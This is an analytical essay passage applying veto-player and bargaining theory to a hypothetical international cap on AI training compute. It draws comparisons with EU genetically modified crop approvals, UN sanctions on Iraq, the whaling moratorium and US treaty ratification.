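Veto players preserve the default, meaning whatever applies if the council deadlocks, which may not be the policy in force. The effect of an extra member therefore also depends on the default. If the cap of 24 stays in place, a fourth state with an ideal point of 23.5 blocks every increase. If the cap lapsed to 28, that state would accept anything from 19 to 28, and its veto would change nothing. Under that default, a state with an ideal point of 28 would block every agreement.

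The cautious side can benefit if a lapse would lead to larger training runs. If runs would reach 29 without a cap, C would accept 25 to prevent it. If they would reach 29.5, C would accept 24.5, which is what A wants. But A gets this only if it writes the proposal. If C writes it, C proposes 27 and A has to agree. C's proposal would then permit more than 300 times as much computing power as A's, compared with about three times as much when the cap of 24 stands. Oregon's superintendents gained from a bad fallback in the same way.

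Those last figures are a poor basis for a treaty, because they depend on C believing that a lapse would lead to 29.5 and disliking an excess of computing power as much as a shortage. A state that thought it was winning a race might not mind the excess, or might expect to do well outside the council. A moderate lapse also wouldn't help the cautious side. If developers could reach only 26 after a lapse, C would veto any lower cap and the result would be 26, whoever wrote the proposal.

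### Approving genetically modified crops

European governments have disagreed about genetically modified crops since the 1990s, and their deadlocks first halted approvals and later led to dozens of them. No company may sell or grow such a crop in the European Union without authorisation. The European Commission, the Union's executive, drafts each decision, and the member states vote on it by qualified majority.

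The Union authorised 18 genetically modified organisms between 1994 and 1998 and none after October 1998, according to *Chronology*, a Canadian government summary of the dispute. In June 1999 ministers from Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would suspend new authorisations until the Union adopted rules on labelling and tracing the products. Approval required 62 of the 87 votes, so 26 were enough to block it. The five countries held 30, according to the vote weights listed in *EU Member States' Voting for Authorizing Genetically Engineered Crops* (Smart, Blum and Wesseler, 2015). If France, Italy or Greece had dropped out, the other four would have needed a new ally.

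The blocking minority may not fully explain the halt, though. The European Commission's *Reviewing the decision-making process on genetically modified organisms (GMOs)* (2015) mentions a general rule from 1999 that obliged the Commission to adopt its own proposal if the ministers deadlocked. If that rule covered the crops then awaiting approval, five governments could delay an approval but not prevent it once the Commission forced a vote. Smart and colleagues note that little voting took place in those years. The halt may therefore have depended partly on the Commission's reluctance to use its power as agenda setter to call votes.

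Voting resumed under new rules in December 2003, with a sweetcorn called Bt11. Six countries voted for it, six voted against and three abstained, giving supporters 33 of the 62 weighted votes they needed (Times Higher Education, *Member States fail to agree on new GM authorisation*). Ministers also deadlocked, so the decision returned to the Commission. The United States had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organisation, and the Commission indicated that it would "most likely" approve the corn (Times Higher Education, 2004). A year later, Lab Online's *EU ministers uphold sovereign right to ban GMOs* described the halt as "lifted last year by a legal default".

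The governments kept disagreeing. For the period from December 2003 to early 2015, Smart and colleagues counted 61 ballots in the committee of national experts and 57 at the higher level, where ministers and later an appeal committee voted. They found one qualified majority in the lower committee and none at the higher level, while the European Commission counts none at either. Deadlock is unusual in such committees. In 2014, only 46 of their 1,908 votes on all subjects ended without an opinion. Yet by 2015 the Union had approved 61 genetically modified crops for import and processing, because the Commission could approve a crop itself after each deadlock.

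This default may also have made it easier for governments to keep disagreeing. European farmers rely heavily on imported soya, mostly from countries that grow mainly modified varieties, yet the European Commission observes that this dependence has not affected how governments vote. A plausible reason is that ministers could vote against a modified soybean to please voters at home and still count on the Commission to let it in. Smart and colleagues found in a statistical analysis that the country voting explained most of the pattern, and that the type of crop and its intended use added very little. That fits ministers who were expressing a general attitude towards modified crops, but it also fits ministers who sincerely held one.

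Approvals for growing modified crops in Europe went differently. By 2015 European farmers could grow only one, an insect-resistant maize that had won a qualified majority in 1998. In February 2014, 19 countries opposed another maize, 1507, while five supported it and four abstained. The opponents fell short of a qualified majority, so the European Commission could have approved the maize. The Commission wrote in 2015 that it may not put off such decisions indefinitely. But in March 2017 governments voted on maize 1507 again, deadlocked again and sent it back to the Commission, the German broadcaster DW reported.

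A default that an official has to carry out is weaker than an automatic one. If an AI treaty allowed a secretariat to raise the cap after a deadlock, the secretariat might do so when most members were mildly in favour or indifferent, but hesitate when 19 out of 28 had just voted no. A cap set to rise by 0.5 on 1 January would rise regardless of members' views. A large enough opposing majority can also take the decision away from the official. When the European Commission tried in 2005 to make several countries lift their national bans on genetically modified crops, 22 governments voted the order down, according to Lab Online.

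### Sanctions without an end date

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United Nations Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq and set no end date. Lifting the ban required another resolution, which any of the five permanent members could veto, so one of them could keep the sanctions going even if the other fourteen Council members wanted to end them. In 1993 the legal scholar David Caron called this the "reverse veto". The trade ban lasted until May 2003, after the United States and its allies had overthrown the Iraqi government.

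The Council set time limits on many later sanctions. The arms embargo it placed on Ethiopia and Eritrea in May 2000, for instance, was for twelve months. Extending sanctions beyond their time limit takes a new resolution, so any one permanent member can end them by vetoing it.

If the United States and China both held vetoes on an AI council, either could block the lifting of a pause that had no end date, or the renewal of one that expired. A government that isn't sure what it will want in five years has good reason to fear an open-ended pause, because a rival could hold it to the pause indefinitely. It might refuse to join. Starting a pause could then require a time limit, even though the limit would make the pause easier to end.

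The comparison with Iraq is imperfect because Iraq suffered most of the harm from the sanctions and had no veto over them. A member of an AI council that vetoed an increase in the limit would also be restricting its own companies.

### When the proposer knows more

Oregon's superintendents had an advantage besides the fallback. The state gave each district a grant averaging about $229 per pupil, and Ladha and colleagues estimated that voters behaved as if almost none of this money existed. Voters would approve a local budget without realising that the grant came on top of it, which raised spending by roughly 30 percent. Because a district could also spend the grant after a failed vote, these voters thought the fallback was worse than it was, which strengthened the threat of closure in many districts.

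A council would have much the same problem with developers. A company that has trained a model knows more than any delegate about what the model can do and which safeguards are practical. Its government might propose a package, such as a tenfold increase in the cap combined with certain safety tests. The delegates would see only this package, not the alternatives the company had considered and dropped.

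*The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) shows how this can prevent agreements that would benefit both sides. In the model, a proposer privately sees several possible policies and puts one forward. The responder, who often cannot tell what the proposal is worth, either accepts it or keeps the status quo.

In the paper's main example, a policy is worth x to the proposer and 2 − x to the responder, and the status quo is worth nothing to either. The value of x is random, with an average of 1. About 86 percent of policies have an x below 2 and so benefit both sides, which means a responder offered a random policy should accept it. But if the responder can never check x, the proposer puts forward the policy with the highest x. With three policies to choose from, the highest x averages 1.83 and the responder still gains on average by accepting, but with four it averages 2.08 and the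 responder does better to refuse everything.

If there are eight possible policies and the responder has a one in four chance of being able to evaluate the one it receives, the proposer offers a policy that benefits both sides about 84 percent of the time, yet only 34 percent of proposals pass. If the responder approved every proposal it couldn't evaluate, the proposer would be tempted to cherry-pick. Rejecting them all would be a mistake, because the proposer would then have no reason to cherry-pick. The responder therefore approves about 17 percent of the proposals it can't evaluate and rejects the rest.

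This leaves both sides worse off. The proposer earns 0.58 on average and the responder 0.10. If the proposer could bind itself to offer only policies that benefited both, it would earn 1.47 and the responder 0.53. Both would do better even if the policy were picked at random, because the responder would then have no reason to be suspicious. Ali and colleagues also find that both can gain when the responder is more likely to be able to evaluate a proposal, mainly because more proposals pass. If that carries over to a council, developers who want a higher cap have a selfish reason to let independent inspectors examine their models.

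The trap depends on the assumption that an average proposal is good for the responder. A very cautious state may think that most increases would harm it. It would then refuse an increase it couldn't evaluate, even if it didn't suspect anyone of cherry-picking.

The default also affects which proposals the responder accepts. Suppose that rejection lowered the responder's payoff by 1 instead of leaving it unchanged, as it might if a cap were about to lapse. A responder who could never check would then accept the proposer's favourite out of up to ten policies, instead of up to three. More proposals would therefore pass as an expiry date approached, but the proposer would also have more room to choose one that suited only itself.

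### When the veto holder knows more

A council member has private information too, because it knows its own ideal point better than the others do. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2023), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, study a proposer who can keep making offers to a veto holder without knowing exactly what the veto holder wants. The veto holder may reject an offer it prefers to the status quo, in the hope of a better one.

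The two-type example translates easily into caps. Suppose the default cap is 24, and C, which wants 27, needs the consent of one other state. C doesn't know whether that state's ideal point is 25.2 or 25.8. At 25.2, the state will accept at most 26.4. At 25.8, it would accept 27 if it had to, but would much prefer 26.4. So if C opens with 27 and the state expects C to come down to 26.4 after a refusal, the state refuses whichever ideal point it has. The pause continues in the meantime, even though a state at 25.8 would prefer either offer to the cap of 24.

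C's way out is to start with an offer just below 24.6. A state whose ideal point is 25.2 accepts, because it knows that C will otherwise ask for 27, which it would reject, leaving it with 24. A state at 25.8 refuses, because 27 is slightly closer to its ideal than the first offer. C can infer from the refusal that the state is at 25.8 and then insist on 27. Ali and colleagues call this leapfrogging. The risk is that C gets only a very small increase if the state is the cautious one, at 25.2. With these numbers, C should try leapfrogging only if it thinks there is more than a 75 percent chance that the state is at 25.8. Otherwise it should settle for 26.4.

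The theory doesn't determine which way such talks would go. Under some conditions, the same model also allows an outcome in which the proposer opens with a high demand but concedes quickly, and the veto holder gets roughly what it wants. Which outcome occurs depends on what each side expects of the other. Ali and colleagues describe this as a matter of norms, and a new council would have no norms to go by.

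Instead of guessing which cap the other state will accept, C could offer it a choice. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2021) shows that a proposer who is unsure what will provoke a veto can often do better with a menu than with a single proposal. For example, C could let the other state pick any cap between 24 and 27. This is C's best option if, within that range, the other state's ideal cap is more likely to be lower than higher. The other state then gets exactly the cap it wants. If C has reason to expect a more accommodating partner, it should remove the lower end and offer, say, 25 to 27. A menu is harder to use when several states hold vetoes, because A and B would pick different caps and still have to agree on one.

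## Supermajority rules, approval at home and bargains across issues

Many international bodies decide by supermajority. No single state can then block a change, but a small group can, and such a group may keep a pause in place for decades.

### Seven members and four voting rules

Suppose the council has seven members, with ideal points at 24, 24.5, 25, 25.5, 26, 26.5 and 27. States A, B and C from the earlier examples are at 24.5, 25.5 and 27. The cap is 24 and stays there unless enough members vote to change it.

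If four votes are enough, the state in the middle, at 25.5, is decisive. It can join the three keener states to raise any cap below 25.5, or the three more cautious states to lower any cap above 25.5, so only a cap of exactly 25.5 is stable.

If a change needs five votes, the four states that want the highest caps can raise the cap only with the support of the state at 25, which stops wanting an increase once the cap reaches 25. The four most cautious states can lower it only with the support of the state at 26, which doesn't want a cap below 26. A cap from 25 to 26 stays where it is because neither side can find a fifth vote.

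| Votes needed | State that decides on increases | State that decides on reductions | Caps that the members cannot change | Largest increase from 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 25.5 | 25.5 | 25.5 only | 1,000 times |
| 5 of 7 | 25 | 26 | 25 to 26 | 100 times |
| 6 of 7 | 24.5 | 26.5 | 24.5 to 26.5 | 10 times |
| 7 of 7 | 24 | 27 | 24 to 27 | none |

The last column uses the earlier formula, under which a state with ideal point x accepts no cap above 2x − 24. Each extra vote required widens the range of stable caps by one step, and under unanimity the range covers every member's ideal point.

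Under a five-vote rule, the most extreme states lose their influence. The third most cautious state sets the limit on increases, so that row of the table would not change if the state at 24 wanted a cap of 20 instead. A pause at 24 would hold if three states were content with it. Its opponents would then have to win over only the one easiest to persuade, rather than all three as under unanimity.

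Tsebelis (2005), in *The European Convention and the Rome and Brussels IGCS*, measures the difficulty of a voting rule another way, by counting the combinations of members that can pass a proposal. The seven-member council has 128 possible combinations of yes and no votes. Of these, 64 contain at least four yes votes, 29 contain at least five, and one is unanimous. When the European Union had fifteen members and needed 62 of 87 weighted votes, about 8 percent of combinations could pass a law. With 25 members and almost the same threshold, the share fell to 3.6 percent. A draft constitution would have raised it to 22.5 percent, and the version that governments signed in 2004 would have raised it to 10 percent.

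These percentages treat every combination as equally likely, as if each government tossed a coin. Tsebelis admits this and says he would have used the governments' preferences if he had known them. The fall from 8 to 3.6 percent comes mostly from this assumption, because more tosses are less likely to give 72 percent heads. If ten new members were spread along the line as the old ones are, the range of stable policies would hardly change.

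Changing the voting rule may also be harder than changing a policy under it. Poland and Spain had unusually many votes for their populations under the European Union's old voting rule. In December 2003 they blocked the draft treaty that would have abolished those votes, which they could do because amending the rule required unanimity. An AI council that needed five of seven votes to raise the cap might likewise need all seven to lower that requirement to four.

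A supermajority rule also makes policy more stable when members decide several issues at once. If they are deciding on both a cap and an inspection regime, simple majority rule often leaves no stable package, because for any package some majority prefers another. Joseph Greenberg proved in 1979 that a stable package always exists if the required share of votes is greater than d/(d + 1), where d is the number of issues and members' preferences are reasonably well behaved. With two issues the share must exceed two-thirds, so five of the council's seven votes are enough, but with three it must exceed three-quarters, which takes six votes.

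### Forty years without a majority to lift the whaling ban

The International Whaling Commission has kept a pause in force under a supermajority rule since 1986. Its binding rules are in a document called the Schedule. Changing the Schedule takes three-quarters of the votes, while a non-binding resolution takes a simple majority, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024).

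The three-quarters rule at first protected whaling. In 1972 a United Nations conference voted 52 to zero for a ten-year halt, but similar proposals in the Commission fell short in 1972, 1973 and 1974, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Whaling commission is marking its 70th anniversary*. The Commission adopted a moratorium in July 1982, by 25 votes to 7 with five abstentions. If two supporters had switched sides, the proposal would have failed. Eight members still had whaling industries, and all except Spain voted against the moratorium, according to EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*.

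The new paragraph in the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season onwards. It also committed the Commission to keep the decision under review and to carry out a comprehensive assessment of its effects "by 1990 at the latest". The ban itself had no expiry date, so the limit would stay at zero if members failed to agree after the assessment. Just over a quarter of the votes had been enough for whaling countries to keep hunting before the ban took effect, and the same share was enough for their opponents to keep the ban afterwards.

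The Commission's scientists developed a method for setting safe catch limits, and the Commission endorsed it in 1994. But members had decided not to consider any limit above zero until they agreed on other matters, including a system of inspectors and observers (International Whaling Commission 1999). Talks on these matters went on until 2007, when the Commission recognised they were at an impasse. Some governments probably wanted reliable inspections, while others wanted no whaling on any terms, and both could vote to keep talking. A pause on AI that was due to end "when the science is ready" could last just as long, because members would have to vote on whether it was ready.

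Support for whaling rose and fell in the meantime:

| Year | Proposal | For | Against | Share in favour | Share needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Moratorium | 25 | 7 | 78% | 75% | Passed |
| 2006 | Declaration that the moratorium is no longer necessary | 33 | 32 | 51% | Over 50% | Passed, not binding |
| 2018 | Japan's package for resuming whaling | 27 | 41 | 40% | 75% | Failed |
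| 2018 | Whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic | 39 | 25 | 61% | 75% | Failed |
| 2024 | Resolution supporting the moratorium | 37 | 12 | 76% | Over 50% | Passed, not binding |
| 2024 | Whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic | 40 | 14 | 74% | 75% | Failed |

The 2006 declaration was the first vote the whaling side had won in twenty years, according to Green Left's *Whaling moratorium threatened*. Lifting the ban would have taken 49 of those 65 votes instead of 33. Members at the same meeting rejected Japan's request to let coastal communities catch 150 minke whales a year. In 2018 Japan proposed a process for setting catch limits on abundant species and lost by the margin in the table. That figure comes from an animal welfare group, as cited in One Green Planet's *International Whaling Commission rejected Japan's proposal resume commercial whaling*.

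The three-quarters rule has also obstructed countries that oppose whaling. In 2024 the proposed South Atlantic sanctuary failed "by just one or two votes", according to Humane Society International's *Bitter disappointment as pro-whaling nations at IWC block South Atlantic whale sanctuary*. In October 2026 it fell four votes short, and taz's *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger* (2026) reports that some supporters, such as Finland and Luxembourg, were not at the meeting in Tasmania. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Alberts, 2026) reports that Antigua and Barbuda and its allies proposed a resolution there that opened a path back to commercial whaling, but Grenada withdrew it on the last day. The moratorium remains in force, and the Commission now has 89 members.

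Opponents of commercial whaling had more than three-quarters of the votes in 1982, slightly less than half in 2006 and about three-quarters in 2024. In that time the Commission neither lifted the moratorium nor created the South Atlantic sanctuary. The theory predicts this lack of change when the range of stable policies is wide.

### Countries that kept whaling

The whaling moratorium never bound every member of the International Whaling Commission. Greenpeace's *International Whaling Commission* explains that any member that objects to a decision within 90 days is exempt from it. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the moratorium. Japan later withdrew its objection but kept catching whales under an exception for scientific research, until the International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that its Antarctic programme took more whales than the research justified. Japan then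 announced new research programmes, but it left the Commission in 2019 and now hunts whales commercially.

Norway relied on its objection to the ban. After the Commission refused to set a quota under the new scientific method, Norway announced in 1993 that it would hunt minke whales again and set its own quota of 296, according to EBSCO's *Norway Resumes Whaling in Defiance of International Ban*. Iceland had not objected in time, so it left in 1992 and later asked to return with an exemption from the ban. Members voted 25 to 20 in 2002 to uphold an earlier refusal, Just Food reported, but Iceland rejoined with the exemption later that year and resumed commercial whaling in 2006. Its government now plans to submit a bill in February 2027 that could ban whaling, according to AsiaOne's *Iceland to consider whaling ban, potentially leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026).

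Even so, the three countries together caught only 825 whales in 2023, according to ThePrint, whereas whalers worldwide took nearly 70,000 a year in the 1960s. The moratorium was not the only cause of this drop. Mongabay's *Global moratorium on whaling a defining moment turns 40* (2026) notes that whaling was already declining by the 1970s because whales had become scarce and consumers had lost interest, and that some fleets had stopped before the ban.

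The most important difference from AI is that in 1982 the International Whaling Commission closed a shrinking industry that most of its members didn't have, while a pause on AI would hold back a growing industry in which the most powerful members had invested heavily. Whales can recover while three countries go on hunting a few hundred a year, but a single developer that trained far above the cap might cause the accident the pause was meant to prevent. A right to object within 90 days would therefore defeat the purpose of an AI cap, since the states with frontier developers would be the most likely to use it, but without that right those states might never join.

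Departures also change the balance of votes. Japan's departure from the Commission removed a pro-whaling vote, which made the moratorium slightly harder to overturn, but it also freed Japan from the moratorium. If state C left the council of seven, the remaining members would be more cautious on average, but their cap would no longer apply to C's companies.

New members also change the balance of votes. The International Whaling Commission had 37 members at the 1982 vote, and any country that accepts its treaty may join and get one vote. Discover Wildlife's *International Whaling Commission* accuses Japan of recruiting members by giving them hundreds of millions of pounds in aid in return for votes. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a government sold its vote or received aid for other reasons. But an AI council with open membership would give both supporters and opponents of a pause a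 reason to recruit members.

### When a state's vote needs consent at home

A government may like a proposal but be unable to accept it until a parliament, a court or the voters approve. Suppose state A's government would accept a cap of up to 25, but its parliament has an ideal point of 24.25 and so, by the usual formula, accepts no cap above 24.5. A state can vote yes only if all its domestic veto players agree, so its limit is the strictest of theirs.

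In the council of three, where A, B and C all hold a veto, needing its parliament's approval helps A's government. C would otherwise propose a cap of 25, which leaves A no better off than before. Because the parliament must also agree, C can get no more than 24.5, which is exactly what A's government wants. Thomas Schelling called this advantage the paradox of weakness. The risk is that a parliament that preferred a cap of 24 would reject every increase, including the one its own government wanted.

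Consent at home also matters when no state has a veto on the council. In the council of seven with a five-vote rule, suppose the state at 26 needs approval from a legislature at 24.2. The state now refuses anything above 24.4, so the states seeking an increase need A as their fifth vote, and A accepts at most 25. The legislature's approval requirement thus reduces the largest possible increase from a hundredfold to tenfold.

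The European constitution shows how many such hurdles an agreement can face. All 25 governments signed it in October 2004. *Reforming the equilibrium* (König and Finke, 2007) lists the requirements for ratification. Fifteen countries needed a simple majority in parliament, six of them in two chambers. The other ten needed larger majorities, as high as five-sixths in Denmark. Ten countries had also announced referendums. On 29 May 2005, 55 percent of French voters rejected the text, and almost 62 percent of Dutch voters did so three days later.

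Domestic opinion can also push a reluctant government towards agreement. König and Finke compared the positions of governments, parliaments and voters on 65 disputed issues, using interviews with 82 experts. Governments that preferred the existing treaty were less likely to block a change when their parliament or their voters wanted it, even in countries with no referendum planned. A government that wanted to keep a pause on AI could therefore face pressure at home to lift it, for example if voters thought a higher cap would bring better medicines.

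In *Vetoing Co-operation* (2007), Edward Mansfield, Helen Milner and Jon Pevehouse found that states with more domestic veto players were less likely to form preferential trade agreements, whose members charge each other lower tariffs than they charge outsiders. They used data on pairs of countries since 1950. Each additional veto player makes it more likely that some group with something to lose can stop the deal or demand compensation.

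That fits the theory better than Boockmann's study of labour conventions, which found no such effect. This may be because a trade agreement hurts identifiable industries, while a country can often ratify a labour convention without changing much. A pause on AI would resemble a trade agreement, because the companies that stood to lose would know it and could lobby every veto player. But countries with many veto players differ from others in many ways, and a statistical study can control for only some of them.

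### Congress and the president after November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027, the law firm WilmerHale reports in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). President Trump remains in office, so the two parties will share control over whether the United States joins a treaty. Under the Constitution, the president negotiates a treaty, two-thirds of the senators present must consent to it, and the president then decides whether to ratify it. If all 100 senators vote, 34 of them can block it.

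A Congress that wanted a pause therefore couldn't make Trump negotiate one, and Trump rejected a slowdown in September. A president who did want one would need support from senators in both parties. Presidents have avoided the two-thirds rule by making many international agreements with ordinary majorities in both houses or on their own authority. But a cap on what private companies may do would probably require a law, which needs the president's signature or two-thirds of both houses.

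If the United States had already joined a council, the same division could help keep a pause in place. Congress could require the American delegate to get its approval before voting for a higher cap. It has done something similar at the International Monetary Fund, where important decisions take 85 percent of the votes and the United States holds about 16 percent, enough to block them. American law forbids the government to agree to certain changes there without Congress's approval. In December 2010 the Fund's governors approved a reform that gave emerging economies a larger say, but Congress didn't approve it until December 2015, and it took effect the next month.

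Congress would have less control over whether the United States stayed in the treaty. Presidents have left treaties without a Senate vote, as Trump did in 2019 with the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. A president can therefore withdraw alone from a treaty that needed the approval of 67 senators.

### Adding a second issue

So far, each state has judged proposals only by the cap they would set. But governments also want other things from one another, and one can offer a concession on one issue in exchange for a vote on another.

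Suppose states A, B and C again hold vetoes, along with state D, whose ideal point is 24. The cap is already at 24, so D blocks every increase. To compare the cap with other goods, assume that each step between the cap and a state's ideal point costs that state the equivalent of $10 billion a year, or $20 billion for C because it has the most valuable AI companies. Raising the cap from 24 to 24.5 then costs D $5 billion a year and benefits the other three.

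C also has export controls that stop D from buying advanced chips, which D wants for its hospitals and universities. Lifting the controls would cost C $6 billion a year in lost advantage and would be worth $8 billion to D. Neither state would make a concession without getting one in return, but all four states gain if C lifts the controls and D accepts a higher cap.

| State | Effect of raising the cap to 24.5 | Effect of lifting export controls | Total, in $ billion a year |
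|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| B | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| C | +10 | −6 | +4 |
| D | −5 | +8 | +3 |

Larger payments could raise the cap as far as 25.5. Between 24.5 and 25.5, B and C together gain $30 billion from each step, and A and D together lose $20 billion, so B and C could compensate them and still gain. Above 25.5, only C gains, and its $20 billion a step is less than the $30 billion that the others lose.

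Payments could also help to keep a cap low. If the cap were about to lapse to 28, C would reject any renewal below 26. A, B and D would together gain $15 billion from a cap of 25.5 instead of 26, and C would lose $10 billion, so they could pay C to accept it. The cap ends up at 25.5 whichever default applies, and the default affects only who pays. This applies the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people who can bargain freely and at no cost will reach the most valuable outcome wherever they start.

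The result depends heavily on states being able to put a price on everything at stake. A state that fears a catastrophe may refuse any sum, or may want more compensation for the danger than anyone can afford. A poor state might accept a risk for an amount that a rich one would find trivial, so the outcome counted as "most valuable" would partly be the one that richer states prefer.

There is some evidence that governments trade across issues. König and Finke found that the European negotiators were more likely to change a provision when the governments' combined gains from the change were larger, after allowing for the views of parliaments and voters in reluctant countries. Bargaining with compensation would produce this pattern. However, a change with large combined gains also tends to have few opponents, so it might pass without compensation.

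Adding an issue to a package gives the other parties something to gain, but also something to refuse. At its 2010 meeting in Morocco, the International Whaling Commission failed to agree on a package of recommendations from a long negotiation on its future. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, delegates couldn't agree on the moratorium, scientific whaling, catch limits, sanctuaries or trade. Japan said the main obstacle was the demand that it end its Antarctic hunt.

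### Broken promises and members who hold out for payment

If State D votes for the higher cap first, State C might keep its export controls. D couldn't then reverse its vote, because lowering the cap from 24.5 would need the consent of all four states, and C would refuse. If C lifts the controls first, D might buy its chips and then vote no. No higher authority can make the two governments keep their word, so each might prefer no deal to going first.

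They could reduce the danger by raising the cap slightly with each delivery of chips, or by agreeing that the higher cap lapses if deliveries stop. But the council would still need a way to decide whether C had delivered, and a lapse can't undo a completed training run. D would also need to trust people who weren't at the negotiating table. An American president might promise access to chips, but Congress could refuse the money or a later president could bring back the controls.

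Even when promises are reliable, the prospect of payment gives members a reason to object. A and B both gain from a cap of 24.5 and would vote for it without payment. But each has a veto, and C can't see their ideal points. If A and B each pretended to oppose the increase and demanded $3 billion, C would need $6 billion but have only $4 billion left after lifting the controls, so the bargain would fail. If a council becomes known for paying reluctant members, more members will probably claim to be reluctant.

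A supermajority rule makes it harder for one member to hold out for a large payment, since the side that wants a higher cap can turn to another member instead. It also changes who gets compensated. In the council of seven with a five-vote rule, the cap can rise to 26 without payment. If the other six states value each step at $10 billion, as A and B do, C can raise it to 26.5 by paying only about $5 billion a year to the state that prefers 25. The states that prefer 24 and 24.5 would lose $25 billion and $15 billion a year, but the other five states could outvote them without compensating them.

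## Repeated votes: standstill, small steps or sudden jumps

A council that raises the cap to 25 this year can vote on 26 next year. But as long as the members' preferences stay the same, opponents of a pause can't win in the council of three by asking for a little more at every meeting. Once C has got the cap raised to 25, A vetoes every further increase and C vetoes every reduction, so the cap stays at 25.

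Asking for less at first wouldn't help C either. If C proposed 24.5, A would agree. A would then have the cap it wanted and no reason to accept more. C does best by taking the largest increase it can get in the first vote.

So repeated voting alone cannot explain a cap that rises in several steps. A schedule in the treaty could raise it without a vote. The members' ideal points could move, perhaps because better training methods change what a given amount of computing power can do. Or an agenda setter could win each vote with a different coalition.

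*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) works out when this last method succeeds. A single agenda setter who makes enough proposals in a row gets her favourite policy if, for every other policy, there is an alternative that both she and a majority prefer to it. This condition almost always holds when a majority decides three or more issues at once, but usually fails with only one or two. Side payments make it hold for any number of issues if nobody has a veto. The council of three decides one issue and has three vetoes, so C cannot use this method.

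### Yearly votes as evidence arrives

Suppose that each year, between meetings, the states learn that tests on existing models have gone well. Every ideal point then rises by 0.3, so each state would choose about twice as much computing power as the year before. C writes one proposal a year, and the delegates consider only the current vote. The cap has just reached 25.

| Year | A's ideal point | Highest cap A accepts | Cap after the vote | Increase |
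|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.8 | 25 | 25 | none |
| 2 | 25.1 | 25.2 | 25.2 | 1.6 times |
| 3 | 25.4 | 25.6 | 25.6 | 2.5 times |
| 4 | 25.7 | 25.8 | 25.8 | 1.6 times |
| 5 | 26.0 | 26.2 | 26.2 | 2.5 times |

The cap stays at 25 in year 1, although all three states have become more relaxed about scale-up, because A's ideal point is still below it. From year 2 the cap rises every year. The steps alternate in size because C always proposes a cap as far above A's ideal point as the old cap was below it. A large step leaves the cap well above A's ideal point, so after the next year's evidence A will accept only a small one. If A wrote the proposals, the cap would also stay at 25 in year 1, then rise to 25.1 in year 2 and by 0.3 a year after that, reaching 26 in year 5.

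The outcome depends on the timing of the evidence as well as the amount. Suppose the states learned nothing for four years and then read a single report that moved every ideal point by 1.5, the same total as before. A's ideal would jump to 26 while the cap was still 25, so A would accept anything up to 27, and C would get a hundredfold increase in the cap in one vote. The new cap would be more than six times the one that yearly votes produced from the same evidence. A council that met only every five years would reach the same result. Frequent meetings help the cautious state in this example because C never gets to bargain from a cap that A finds much too low.

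Modest good news raises the cap, but modest bad news does not lower it. By year 5, C's ideal point is 28.5. If an accident then lowered every ideal point by a full step, A and B would both want a cap below the current 26.2, but C, now at 27.5, would veto any reduction. C would agree to one only if its ideal point fell by more than 2.3 steps, meaning that it wanted less than 1/200 of the computing power it had wanted before the accident. A delegate from state A who noticed this difference between good and bad news might start to vote differently.

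### When members look ahead

If everyone trusts the trend, A will accept a larger increase when it looks ahead. In year 2, for example, A might judge a proposal by adding up the cap's distance from its ideal this year and next. If A refuses any increase, the cap is 0.1 from its ideal this year. Next year A's ideal will be 25.4, and C will be able to push the cap from 25 to 25.8, which is 0.4 away, for a total of 0.5. A cap of 25.5 now would be 0.4 too high this year and 0.1 too high next year, which gives the same total. A would therefore accept up to 25.5 in year 2 instead of 25.2, and C would ask for 25.5. The cap would then stay there in year 3, having risen in one larger step instead of two small ones.

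The result changes when the evidence could go either way. Suppose, for simplicity, that the council is voting yes or no on one increase. Recent tests look good, and A would gain the equivalent of $2 billion this year from the higher cap. There is an even chance that next year's tests look bad, in which case the higher cap would cost A $6 billion that year, and C would still favour it and veto a return to the lower one. If next year's tests look good, A can vote for the increase then, so it gains nothing next year by having voted for it now. Voting yes now would therefore gain A $2 billion this year but lose it an average of $3 billion next year, so A votes no even though it favours the increase today.

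Dziuda and Loeper (2011), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, study this motive in general. A status quo is endogenous when the previous decision sets it, as with most laws. In their example, all parties may want more government spending in a recession, but fiscal conservatives hold back because they expect the left to veto a return to lower spending when the economy recovers. In a boom, the left refuses cuts it would otherwise accept because it expects conservatives to veto a later increase.

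Dziuda and Loeper model two players who choose between two policies in each period. A random shock each period changes how much both players like each policy, but one player always likes the first policy more than the other player does. The current policy stays unless both vote to replace it. Dziuda and Loeper prove that each player's votes favour one policy more than its actual preferences do, and that this bias makes the players disagree more often.

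The default matters to a player only when the two players disagree, because when they agree they can change it. So each player defends the policy it will want during disagreements, even if it usually wants the other. In one worked example, both players prefer the same policy on average, though one only barely does. They want different policies 34 percent of the time but vote differently 77 percent of the time, so 43 percent of the time they vote differently despite wanting the same policy.

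The gap is so large because each player's caution makes the other more cautious. State A is reluctant to approve an increase because it expects C to block a return to the lower cap. After a worrying accident, C might want a lower cap for a year, but it knows A is reluctant to approve increases and expects the cap to stay low for much longer, so it votes against the reduction. That makes any increase even harder to reverse, and A becomes more reluctant to approve one. If the players care enough about the future, the process can end in complete gridlock, where each votes the same way whatever the evidence. *Dynamic collective choice with endogenous status quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2016, the published version) shows that this can happen even to players whose preferences are almost identical.

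This is the strongest theoretical reason to expect a standstill under a pause. In the basic model, a pause lasts as long as the most cautious member wants it, but here it can last through years in which every member would like a higher cap.

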